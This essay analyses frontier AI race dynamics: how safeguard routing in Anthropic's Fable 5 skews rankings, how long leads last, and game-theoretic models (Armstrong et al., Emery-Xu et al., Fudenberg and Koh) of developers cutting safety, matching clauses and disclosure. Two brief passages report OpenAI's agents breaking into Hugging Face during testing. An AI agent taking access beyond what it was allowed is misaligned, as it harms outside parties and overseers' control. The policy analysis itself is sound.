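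Anthropic's launch on 9 June 2026 shows how safeguards can affect a ranking. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards and was the public version. When a request triggered those safeguards, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly scientific questions, so Fable's score of 64.9 was partly based on the older model's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5 because it was not publicly released.

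The size of the error is unknown. For example, if the index were the share of tasks a model solved, and Opus 4.8 solved half of the tasks passed to it while Mythos 5 would have solved three quarters, the score would be 2 points too low. Anthropic's lead would then be nearly 7 points instead of nearly 5.

Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index on 27 October with a score of 58. Gemini 4 Carbon then passed it, and by 17 November Fable 5.2 was ahead of both, so in the rankings Anthropic lost the lead to Google and regained it within three weeks. However, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that outside evaluators had tested Fable 5.2 before its release, so Anthropic very probably had the model, or something close to it, while Google was in first place. Google may never have been ahead of what Anthropic had in house.

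Restricted versions add to the uncertainty. Mythos 5.2, the less guarded version of Fable 5.2, is available only to approved organisations, and OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing. A company that holds back its strongest system out of caution looks weaker than it is, so rivals may wrongly believe they have caught up.

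Anthropic's policy reduces this problem for its own models. If it determines that a model in internal use poses risks, from automated research or from dangerous goals, well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. If Anthropic had a seven-week lead, more than half of it could still pass before a rival learned of the model.

### What a seven-week lead can cover

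Suppose a leader is seven weeks ahead and must stop work to build a safeguard. If its rivals keep their pace, each week of waiting shortens its lead by a week. A two-week delay would leave it five weeks ahead, while a three-month (13-week) delay would leave it six weeks behind.

More generally, if the lead is *L* weeks and the delay is *D* weeks, the remaining lead is *L* − *D* × (*r* − *s*), where *r* is the rivals' speed during the delay and *s* is the leader's, both as a share of normal speed. The table gives the remaining lead in weeks, with a minus sign where the leader has fallen behind.

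| Situation | After 2 weeks' delay | After 13 weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops, rivals keep their pace | 5 | −6 |
| Leader works at half speed, rivals keep their pace | 6 | 0.5 |
| Leader stops, rivals work half as fast again | 4 | −12.5 |
| Leader stops halfway through its seven weeks, rivals keep their pace | 1.5 | −9.5 |

The lead covers the two-week delay in every row. It barely covers the three-month delay, and only if the leader can keep working at about half speed.

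The most important assumption is that rivals keep their pace, because the leader cannot control that pace and may not be able to observe it. Rivals might speed up if they gain the leader's customers, or slow down if they need the same safeguard. The example also treats the time one model typically stays on top as the company's lead, and assumes that neither side has a stronger unreleased model. If the leader has one, it can wait longer than the published figures suggest, and if a rival has one, the lead may not exist.

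Even o1, which stayed on top for 98 days, longer than any model since GPT-4, would have left OpenAI only a week ahead after a 13-week delay. Under Anthropic's lead term, the delay could also end well before the lead ran out. If Anthropic considered a lead of less than four weeks insignificant, a seven-week lead would oblige it to wait three weeks. That is enough time for the two-week safeguard, but less than a quarter of the time needed for the three-month one.

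## Working out who gains from cutting safety

A seven-week lead is long enough for a two-week safeguard but not a thirteen-week one. What a developer does about the longer safeguard depends on what it expects its rivals to do, which depends on how much they would mind losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues call the model foundational in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on it and other models of AI competition.

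### How the race works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

A team's own safe success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster, so the expected payoff of a winner with safety level *s* is *s*, and each loser's is (1 − *e*) × *s*.

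The score subtracts safety from capability, so both must be in the same unit. One unit of capability is the ground a team loses by taking full precautions instead of none. If full precautions take 35 weeks longer than none, a seven-week lead is a capability gap of 7 ÷ 35 = 0.2. If they take 13 weeks longer, the same lead is a gap of about 0.54. Both figures are calculations from the model's definitions. The gap therefore measures how much more safety than its rival the leader can adopt before its lead is gone, and it grows when precautions take less time, even if the lead in weeks stays the same.

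Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The last case most resembles a race that outsiders can follow in public rankings.

### Why the leader settles at the gap divided by enmity

Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen a safety level *s*. If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. To overtake, it must set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Going lower than necessary only adds risk, so its best level for overtaking is just under *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ.

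Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *e* × *s* > Δ, or *s* > Δ ÷ *e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ ÷ *e*, or at 1 if the gap (Δ) is at least as large as enmity (*e*). Any level above Δ ÷ *e* would give the laggard a reason to cut its own safety further and win. Any level below it would add risk for no benefit, since the leader would win anyway.

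With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 0.6. The leader wins, but the laggard limits how careful the leader can be.

The laggard's safety level matters even though the laggard loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, work out both levels and find that the laggard chooses 1 − *e* times the leader's level, which is 0.2 in the example. The two scores are then equal, and the leader wins the tie. The laggard can expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from letting the leader win and could get no more than 0.2 by overtaking, so it does not try to overtake. If the leader became even slightly safer, the laggard would win with a safety level of 0.2, and the leader's payoff would drop from 0.4 to 0.1.

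Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this point through a series of small cuts, each in response to the last. In the example, both developers might start at full safety. The laggard drops to just under 0.8 and takes the lead. The leader needs only a tiny cut, to just under 1, to get back in front. The laggard goes a little lower, the leader follows, and they continue until the leader is at 0.4 and the laggard at 0.2, where another cut is no longer worthwhile. The leader makes half of the cuts, each in response to one by the laggard.

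### Who has a reason to cut first

The final levels show where a race ends but not who starts it. To find out who does, we can start with both developers at full safety and let one of them change its safety level. The payoffs below are calculated from the model, again with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5.

| Situation | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep full safety | 1 | 0.5 |
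| Only the leader cuts, to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Only the laggard cuts, to just under 0.8 | 0.4 | about 0.8 |
| Both cut until neither gains by cutting further | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The leader gains nothing by cutting safety. It already wins at full safety and receives a payoff of 1, the highest possible in this model, so a cut would only add risk.

The laggard gains about 0.3, going from 0.5 to almost 0.8. In general, its gain is (1 − Δ) − (1 − *e*) = *e* − Δ, or enmity minus the gap. The leader falls from 1 to 0.4 because it no longer wins and the winning system has a one in five chance of causing a disaster.

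The laggard keeps its gain from cutting safety only if the leader has no time to respond. Once both have finished cutting, the laggard has 0.2, less than half of what it had when both were safe. Both therefore prefer mutual restraint to the race that follows, as equal developers do in the prisoner's dilemma, but here only the laggard has a reason to break that restraint.

### Adding a matching clause

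Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include promises, but one can be added. Suppose the leader promises to copy any cut in the laggard's safety level and can do so before the race is decided.

If the laggard cuts safety to 0.8, the leader does the same, keeps its lead of 0.2, and wins. The laggard gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is 0.1 less than it would get at full safety. If the laggard cut to 0.5, the leader would match that too, and the laggard would get 0.25. For any matched cut, the laggard loses the size of the cut times 1 − *e*.

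With the clause in place, the laggard does best at full safety, the leader stays there too, and the disaster probability falls from 0.6 to 0. This depends on the laggard believing the leader. If it thinks the leader will match with probability *q*, a cut to 0.8 is worth 0.8 − 0.4*q*, which is less than the 0.5 it gets at full safety only if *q* is above 75%. In the earlier example of two equal developers, a one-third chance of a response was enough. The required probability is higher here because the laggard loses only 0.1 if the leader matches its cut and gains 0.3 if the leader doesn't.

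To deter the laggard, the leader must also match its entire safety cut. If the leader cut safety only by the tiny amount needed to stay ahead, it would still win, but the laggard would lose almost nothing by trying to overtake it.

Now suppose the laggard makes the same promise and will copy any cut by the leader. This does not change the leader's decision, because the leader already had no reason to cut first. Cutting to 0.8 would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0.8 even if the laggard never responded.

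The second half of the laggard's promise is to keep full safety for as long as the leader does. As with the equal developers, this promise is not credible by itself, because the laggard gains 0.3 by breaking it. Only the leader's reply or outside enforcement can remove that gain. Identical clauses therefore have very different effects on the two developers.

The published terms fit this extension imperfectly. OpenAI's April 2025 clause applies once a rival has released a dangerous system with weaker safeguards. In the model, finishing the system ends the race, so a leader with that clause could respond only after it had lost. Actual releases are less final, and a leader that loses first place for seven weeks can win it back, but under the clause it still can't respond to the laggard's safety cut until the laggard releases its system.

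A leader would give up little by meeting OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival, because a leader with a gap of 0.2 can be up to 0.2 safer than the laggard and still win. The condition would strongly restrain a laggard, because a laggard that must stay safer than the leader can never overtake by cutting safety. This holds only if the laggard also keeps its usual requirements until the leader drops below them.

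### Changing the gap and enmity

The next table varies the two numbers the rule depends on. The last column shows how likely the laggard must think a matching response is before it prefers to keep full safety. This probability, from the extension above, equals (*e* − Δ) ÷ (*e* × (1 − Δ)). All the values are calculated.

| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety level without a clause | Probability of disaster | Laggard's gain from cutting first | Chance of matching needed to deter it |
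|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100% |

A wide gap makes the leader safer and the laggard easier to deter. Once the gap is as large as enmity, the laggard would rather lose than take the risk needed to overtake, so the leader keeps full safety even without any promises.

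Anthropic's lead term requires the company to delay only while it is clearly far ahead, which is when a leader in the model has the least reason to cut corners. As a rival closes in, the leader comes under more pressure to cut safety, and the duty to delay lapses. The term can still slow a company that wants speed for reasons the model ignores, such as revenue. But it does little about the danger the model describes, which comes from a rival close behind.

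Emery-Xu and colleagues find something similar in the spread of nuclear weapons. Most states that could build them, including Argentina and Brazil, have not tried to catch up with the nuclear powers, whose lead is large and public. North Korea has tried, and its enmity is much higher. The comparison is only suggestive, since the treaty against proliferation also offers its members civilian technology, and a state that breaks it risks retaliation.

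High enmity increases the danger and also weakens the matching clause. The clause deters the laggard from cutting safety because the leader would match the cut, and the laggard would then lose to a less safe leader. This hurts the laggard only if it places some value on the leader's safe success. At an enmity of 1 it places none, so it gets 0 whether it keeps full safety or cuts and is matched. Even a small chance that the leader will be too slow to match then makes cutting worthwhile.

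### More teams and cheaper safeguards

In a race without promises, a leader that knows its gap to the second team can ignore the teams further back when it sets its safety level. They have more ground to make up, so a safety level that keeps the second team from overtaking also stops them. With promises, the leader may have to watch more than one team. Suppose three laggards trail by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5, and every team starts at full safety. The nearest laggard gains 0.3 by cutting safety, the next gains 0.2, and the furthest gains nothing, so the leader has to watch the nearest two.

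The number of teams matters because a crowded race is usually closer. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to a maximum, *µ*, equally likely. With *n* teams, the average gap between first and second place is then *µ* ÷ (*n* + 1), a standard result about random draws. The gap shrinks from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the same reason for the falling safety levels in their extension of the model.

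The maximum, *µ*, measures how important capability is compared with precautions. When *µ* is high, teams differ in ability by much more than they could gain by dropping all their safeguards, so dropping them rarely changes who wins. When *µ* is near 0, the teams are almost equally capable and only a difference in precautions can separate them. The model's only equilibrium is then for every team to take no precautions.

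Averaged over all the gaps that can come up, the probability of disaster is

1 − *µ* ÷ (*e* × (*n* + 1))

as long as *µ* is no greater than enmity. Above that point, some leaders are far enough ahead to reach full safety, and because safety cannot rise above 1, the formula gains a correction of (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ (*e* × (*n* + 1) × *µ*ⁿ). The percentages below are calculated from these formulas.

| *µ* | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
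|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 83% | 83% | 92% |
| 1 | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% | 19% | 39% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row. Halving enmity has the same effect as doubling *µ*, because the formula depends only on their ratio. Bova and colleagues use two teams, a *µ* of 2 and an enmity of 0.5 as their typical case and call it neither especially safe nor especially dangerous. In that case, the average probability of disaster is 23%.

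These are averages over hypothetical races, and it is hard to say what *µ* or enmity would be for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the direction of each effect is more useful than its size. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines *µ*, and that little can be done about it beyond steering research towards methods in which taking risks brings little advantage. But capability here is measured in units of safety, so anything that made full safeguards quicker to build would also raise *µ* and widen every gap.

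### If the leader can lose by bad luck

The sharp division between a leader who gains nothing from cutting safety and a laggard who gains much depends on several assumptions, most obviously that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this too strong, because research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. In their version, the chance of winning rises smoothly with the lead in score. For two developers it is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where exp is the exponential function and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. At *m* = 0 each developer has an even chance of winning, and as *m* grows the result approaches that of the original model.

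The table applies their formula to the earlier starting point, where both developers are at full safety and one considers a cut. Each gain is calculated for the best cut available while the other developer stays at full safety. Enmity is 0.5.

| Gap | Decisiveness | Leader's chance of winning at equal safety | Leader's gain from cutting first | Laggard's gain from cutting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
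| 0.2 | Certain winner | 100% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | *m* = 10 | 88% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | *m* = 5 | 73% | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | *m* = 2 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | *m* = 10 | 62% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Luck reduces the laggard's gain from cutting safety, because the laggard has some chance of winning without a cut and a cut no longer guarantees victory. When luck plays a large enough part, neither developer has a reason to cut. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that the race as a whole is usually more dangerous the more decisive it is.

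The last row shows an exception to the claim that the leader never wants to cut safety first. A leader that is barely ahead can lose by bad luck, so it gains from a small cut that protects its lead. The same happens with a gap of 0.2 if enmity is 1 and *m* is 5, although the leader then gains less than 0.01 and the laggard about 0.17. In these cases the laggard's promise to match can deter the leader from cutting first, but it still matters less than the leader's promise, because the laggard's gain remains several times the leader's.

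### If the race lasts more than one round

In the original model, each team chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes work on developers sacrificing safety to finish first as static games, in which each firm decides only once. Real companies can change their safety levels later, and the matching clause depends on this, because a leader can copy a rival's cut only while the race is still going.

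In a longer race, a narrow gap is not always more dangerous than a wide one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait for research to make a technology safer before they use it. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close, the laggard cuts corners while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the one-shot model, by contrast, a gap of 0 always means a safety level of 0. A capable and hostile laggard is the dangerous one in both models, but they differ on whether helping it catch up would raise or lower the risk.

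*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some evidence from an experiment in which pairs of people played the repeated race described earlier for money. In this game, unsafe development pays more but builds up the risk of a setback. Each pair played at least five rounds, and every round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

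Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, as one would expect from the model. This result is tentative. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether the level of risk and the players' own attitudes to risk mattered. Neither hypothesis held up, and they looked at race position afterwards. The effect of being ahead was just significant in one version of their analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113), and it applied when both players had been safe in the previous round. Players who had just chosen the unsafe option were not more careful when they were ahead.

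The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous choice. If the opponent had just chosen unsafely, a player's odds of doing the same were nearly twice as high (calculated from the reported coefficients of 0.61 to 0.64). People therefore matched safety cuts without any clause requiring it. This makes a leader's threat to match more believable, but a habit of matching also spreads unsafe choices made by mistake. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in the model harms everyone.

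### If the loser can also cause a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. A trailing developer can also do harm, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any developer had won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore count the loser's safety level as part of the total. They find that the race gets more dangerous as the loser's share increases, because each developer then bears the full burden of its own precautions but only some of the benefit depends on them.

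Counting the loser's safety level also increases the laggard's gain from cutting first. Suppose the winner's safety level counts for three quarters of the overall level and the loser's for one quarter. If the laggard wins by cutting to just under 0.8 while the leader stays at 1, the overall level is about 0.85. Calculated from the paper's formula, the laggard's gain is then 0.35 instead of 0.3, because it benefits from the leader's precautions.

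### If disaster is worse than losing

Roussel and colleagues object that an enmity of 1 makes losing control of an AI system no worse than living under a rival's supremacy, even though losing control might mean human extinction. In their own model, the harm from a disaster can exceed the benefit of winning.

The objection is weaker for enmities below 1, where a disaster is already worse than a rival's win. The model has three outcomes, and enmity sets only where the middle one, a rival's safe win, falls between the best and the worst. Suppose a developer values its own win at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and a disaster at −1. The rival's win is then halfway between the other two, so rescaling the payoffs to fit the original model gives an enmity of 0.5. If the developer values a disaster at −4, enmity is 0.2, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 can keep full safety. Taking disaster more seriously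 therefore has the same effect on the laggard as disliking its rival less.

The model excludes an enmity above 1, which would describe a developer that prefers a disaster to its rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention this case and set it aside. If enmity did exceed 1, then by calculation a leader with a gap of 0.2 would settle at a safety level of 0.2, the highest at which even a laggard with no precautions could not overtake it. A matching clause would make things worse, because the laggard would cut safety to make the leader do the same. With an enmity of 1.5, for example, the laggard gets −0.5 if both developers keep full safety and −0.4 if both cut to 0.8.

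## What knowledge of rivals' capabilities does to safety

In the previous section's race, both developers know exactly how far apart they are, and a matching clause needs similar knowledge. In some race models, however, knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from learning something true. Disclosure could therefore make a matching clause work better but also make the race more dangerous.

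### Three levels of knowledge

In each of the model's three information cases, a team considering a small cut to its safety level weighs two effects. The cut raises its chance of winning, and winning at safety level *s* is worth *e* × *s* more than losing to a rival with the same level. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins. How large the team expects each effect to be depends on what it knows.

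Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All *n* teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1 ÷ *n*. A cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε ÷ *µ*, where *µ* is the maximum capability, and this gain is worth ε × *e* × *s* ÷ *µ*. The extra risk costs the team ε ÷ *n*. The two are equal when

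*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

and every team keeps full safety if that comes to 1 or more. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. Its chance of being the most capable is (*x* ÷ *µ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is small for a weak team. A weak team therefore gives up little by cutting safety, because it will seldom be the one whose system gets built. Its safety level is

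*s* = *x* ÷ *k*, where *k* = *e* × (*n* − 1) + 1,

again with a limit of 1. Averaged over the capabilities the winner might have, the probability of disaster is 1 − (*n* × *µ*) ÷ ((*n* + 1) × *k*) if *µ* is below *k*, and *k*ⁿ ÷ ((*n* + 1) × *µ*ⁿ) otherwise.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at the gap divided by enmity, and the previous section's formula gives the average probability of disaster.

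Take two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1:

- No information: *s* = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 2) = 1, so the probability of disaster is 0.
- Private information: *k* is 1.5, and the probability is 1 − 2 ÷ (3 × 1.5) = 0.56.
- Public information: 1 − 1 ÷ 1.5 + 0.125 ÷ 1.5 = 0.42.

With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the order of the last two changes:

- No information: *s* = 2 ÷ (1 × 2) = 1, so the probability is again 0.
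- Private information: *k* is 2, and the probability is 4 ÷ (3 × 4) = 0.33.
- Public information: 1 − 2 ÷ 3 + 1 ÷ 12 = 0.42.

The next table adds other values for two teams, all calculated from the same formulas.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
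| 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but it doesn't guarantee safety. In the two worked examples, *µ* is just large enough for ignorant teams to be fully safe, and with a smaller *µ* they would take risks too. More competitors also add risk. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 1, the probability of disaster is 60% even if no team knows any capabilities, including its own.

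Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about themselves and each other. Teams are indeed safest when they have no information, but the statement is misleading about private and public information. As they explain later in the paper, public information can be safer than private information when enmity and *µ* are both low. For two teams, their formulas imply that private information becomes safer once *µ* exceeds about 2.2 if enmity is 0.25, 1.7 if it is 0.5 and 1.6 if it is 0.75. At an enmity of 1, private and public information are equally dangerous up to a *µ* of 1, and private information is safer above that.

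For AI developers, comparing private with public information matters more than comparing either with ignorance, because a company that has tested its own models and read the public rankings can't go back to knowing nothing.

### Who skimps when capabilities are private

With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1.5. A team with a capability of 0.3 chooses 0.2, and one with 0.9 chooses 0.6, so less capable teams take larger risks.

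The team at 0.3 stops at 0.2 because a further small cut would do it as much harm as good. Suppose *µ* is 1 and the team cuts safety by another 0.01. It expects to win 30% of the time, so the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. Stronger teams put more of their capability into safety, so scores are only a third as spread out as capabilities, and the cut takes the team past rivals up to 0.03 more capable. Its chance of winning rises by three percentage points. Winning is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 more than losing, so the gain is also 0.003. The team at 0.9 would lose three times as much from the extra risk, and its loss and gain are equal at 0.6.

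The strong team's choice is more revealing for a matching clause because it doesn't depend on how strong the rival really is. The next table gives the winner's safety level when the leader has a capability of 0.9 and enmity is unchanged.

| Laggard's capability | Capability gap | Winner's safety, private information | Winner's safety, public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
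| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A leader that doesn't know its rival's capability accepts a 40% chance of disaster even against the weakest rival, because it is guarding against a stronger one. Disclosure would let it take full precautions. Against the strongest rival, disclosure raises the probability of disaster from 40% to 90%, because both teams learn how little it would take to change the result.

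By calculation, disclosure makes the winner safer at this level of enmity whenever the laggard has less than two thirds of the leader's capability, which is the case for two thirds of possible pairs. At an enmity of 1, disclosure makes the winner safer for only half of possible pairs.

Public information can nevertheless be worse on average when *µ* is high. Armstrong and colleagues explain that when capabilities are private, a dangerous winner must be weak, so every team must be weak. The chance of that falls in proportion to 1 ÷ *µ*ⁿ for *n* teams. When capabilities are public, a dangerous winner needs only one rival close behind, and the chance of that falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1 ÷ *µ*. Extra competitors can therefore lower the risk if capabilities are private and raise it if they are public. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, going from two teams to five changes the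 risk from 3% to about 1% in the private case and from 10% to 22% in the public case.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity and *µ* are low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust, and so to reach any agreement. For matching clauses, the footnote matters as much as the recommendation, because teams in the model can't respond to each other and use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much safety to give up.

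Developers might also abandon a promise once they learn how their capabilities compare with their rivals'. Bova and colleagues tested this for a windfall clause, a pledge to give away a large share of any extremely large profits from AI, and found that firms rarely wanted to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. It narrows the difference between winning and losing, so it works like a reduction in enmity.

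Under their formulas, the most likely exception is a leader that discovers it is far ahead. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the winner gives away half its profits, and firms value the donations at 80% of what they would value the money. Effective enmity then falls to about 0.28. A leader with a gap of 0.2 can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.72, and its payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65 even after the donation, so a developer that discovers a rival close behind has no reason to back out. A leader with a gap of 0.5 would have kept full safety anyway, so the pledge only lowers its payoff, from 1 to 0.9, which gives it a reason to back out.

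### When luck matters, disclosure is safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues, writing in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, compare the same three levels of knowledge for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a new biological weapon or a powerful AI system. In their version of the model, luck affects the outcome, and decisiveness, *m*, measures how reliably the state with the higher score wins.

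They confirm that ignorance is always at least as safe as private information. Whether private or public information is safer depends on *m*. In their simulation, with a *µ* of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous when *m* is above about 6, and private information is more dangerous when it is below. At an *m* of 6, a state wins about 77% of the time if its score is 0.2 higher and 95% of the time if its score is 0.5 higher (both calculated). By Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, if the higher score always won, the danger at these values would be 49% in both cases, so the difference here comes from luck.

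In this model, disclosure makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but makes them cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. The second effect weakens quickly as luck plays a larger role. Close rivals with public capabilities end up with nearly equal scores, and at equal scores a safety cut of 0.01 adds 2.5 percentage points to a state's chance of winning when *m* is 10 but only 1.25 points when *m* is 5 (calculated). Both states raise their safety levels as this reward for cutting shrinks. With private capabilities, the winner and loser are usually further apart, so a little more luck hardly changes who wins, and safety rises more slowly as luck increases.

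Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with the nuclear example from the previous section and three other historical cases:

- In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping that the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States built faster. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.
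- The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead. The United States had treated its own satellite as a low priority, but launched one within four months.
- South Africa concealed its nuclear weapons from 1979. No rival raced in response, because none knew how far behind it was.

These cases fit the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the result and each has other explanations. The missile race does show that an unsupported claim to be ahead can speed up a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure by the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up.

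Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published their results. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast how long the bomb would take, and the race became more dangerous. Disclosure that helps early in a race may therefore do harm near the end.

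It is unclear how decisive a lead is in the AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, as most new AI models do. But first place in the public rankings has often changed hands within weeks, which suggests that a small lead does little to decide the race. Their model fixes what each state knows, so states can't disclose, spy or bluff, and it doesn't allow agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that, with agreements, information could play a different role by letting states make their behaviour conditional on each other's.

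### Hidden internal models

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, allows for that kind of response. In its model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time. Each earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. A safety threshold, the capability that current safety research can handle, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. If either firm goes above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Firms are pacing when they advance exactly as fast as the threshold, and racing when they advance at full speed.

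Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time before deploying it, and that its rival can't see the model until then. To sustain mutual pacing, each firm threatens to race forever once it sees that its rival has gone faster. A firm that secretly races builds a lead during the deployment lag. If the lag is seven months and the threshold rises at half of full speed, the firm is three and a half months ahead when its rival finds out. The rival can then race, but it can't catch up with a firm going at full speed.

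Whether the threat works depends on how dangerous it is to go above the threshold:

- If the risk is very low, no deployment lag is short enough to sustain pacing. Racing forever pays more than pacing, whatever the rival does.
- At intermediate risk, mutual pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. Beyond that, the profits from a secret head start outweigh the cost of the race that follows.
- If the risk is high, pacing survives at any lag. A firm would rather stay at the threshold than race, even if its rival never responded.

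The following example calculates the maximum lag from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, using invented values. A year of full-speed progress multiplies a firm's profits by about 2.7, and a year of a rival's full-speed progress cuts them by about 55%. Firms discount future profits at 30% a year. The threshold rises at half of firms' full speed, and the risk is constant whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold.

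| Annual rate of disaster above the threshold | Longest lag at which mutual pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 12% | 3 months |
| 15% | 7 months |
| 20% | 14 months |
| 30% | 30 months |
| 50% or more | Any |

In the 15% row, pacing is worth five times a firm's current annual profit. Racing is worth four times that profit if the rival responds at once and five times if the rival takes seven months to find out, so racing secretly is the better choice if the rival takes any longer.

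The table is not an estimate for real companies, because the example makes two doubtful assumptions: that a hidden model earns nothing and that it endangers nobody until its firm deploys it. A company can use an internal model to speed up its research, which would make secrecy more tempting. Internal models can also cause harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and a firm that expected that harm would have less reason to race in secret. These omissions have opposite effects on the limit, so the true limit could be longer or shorter.

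Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to evaluators from METR or a similar organisation working inside the company. Such disclosure shortens the lag and makes pacing possible in more situations, but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, as in the stag hunt that a promise to match creates between equal developers.

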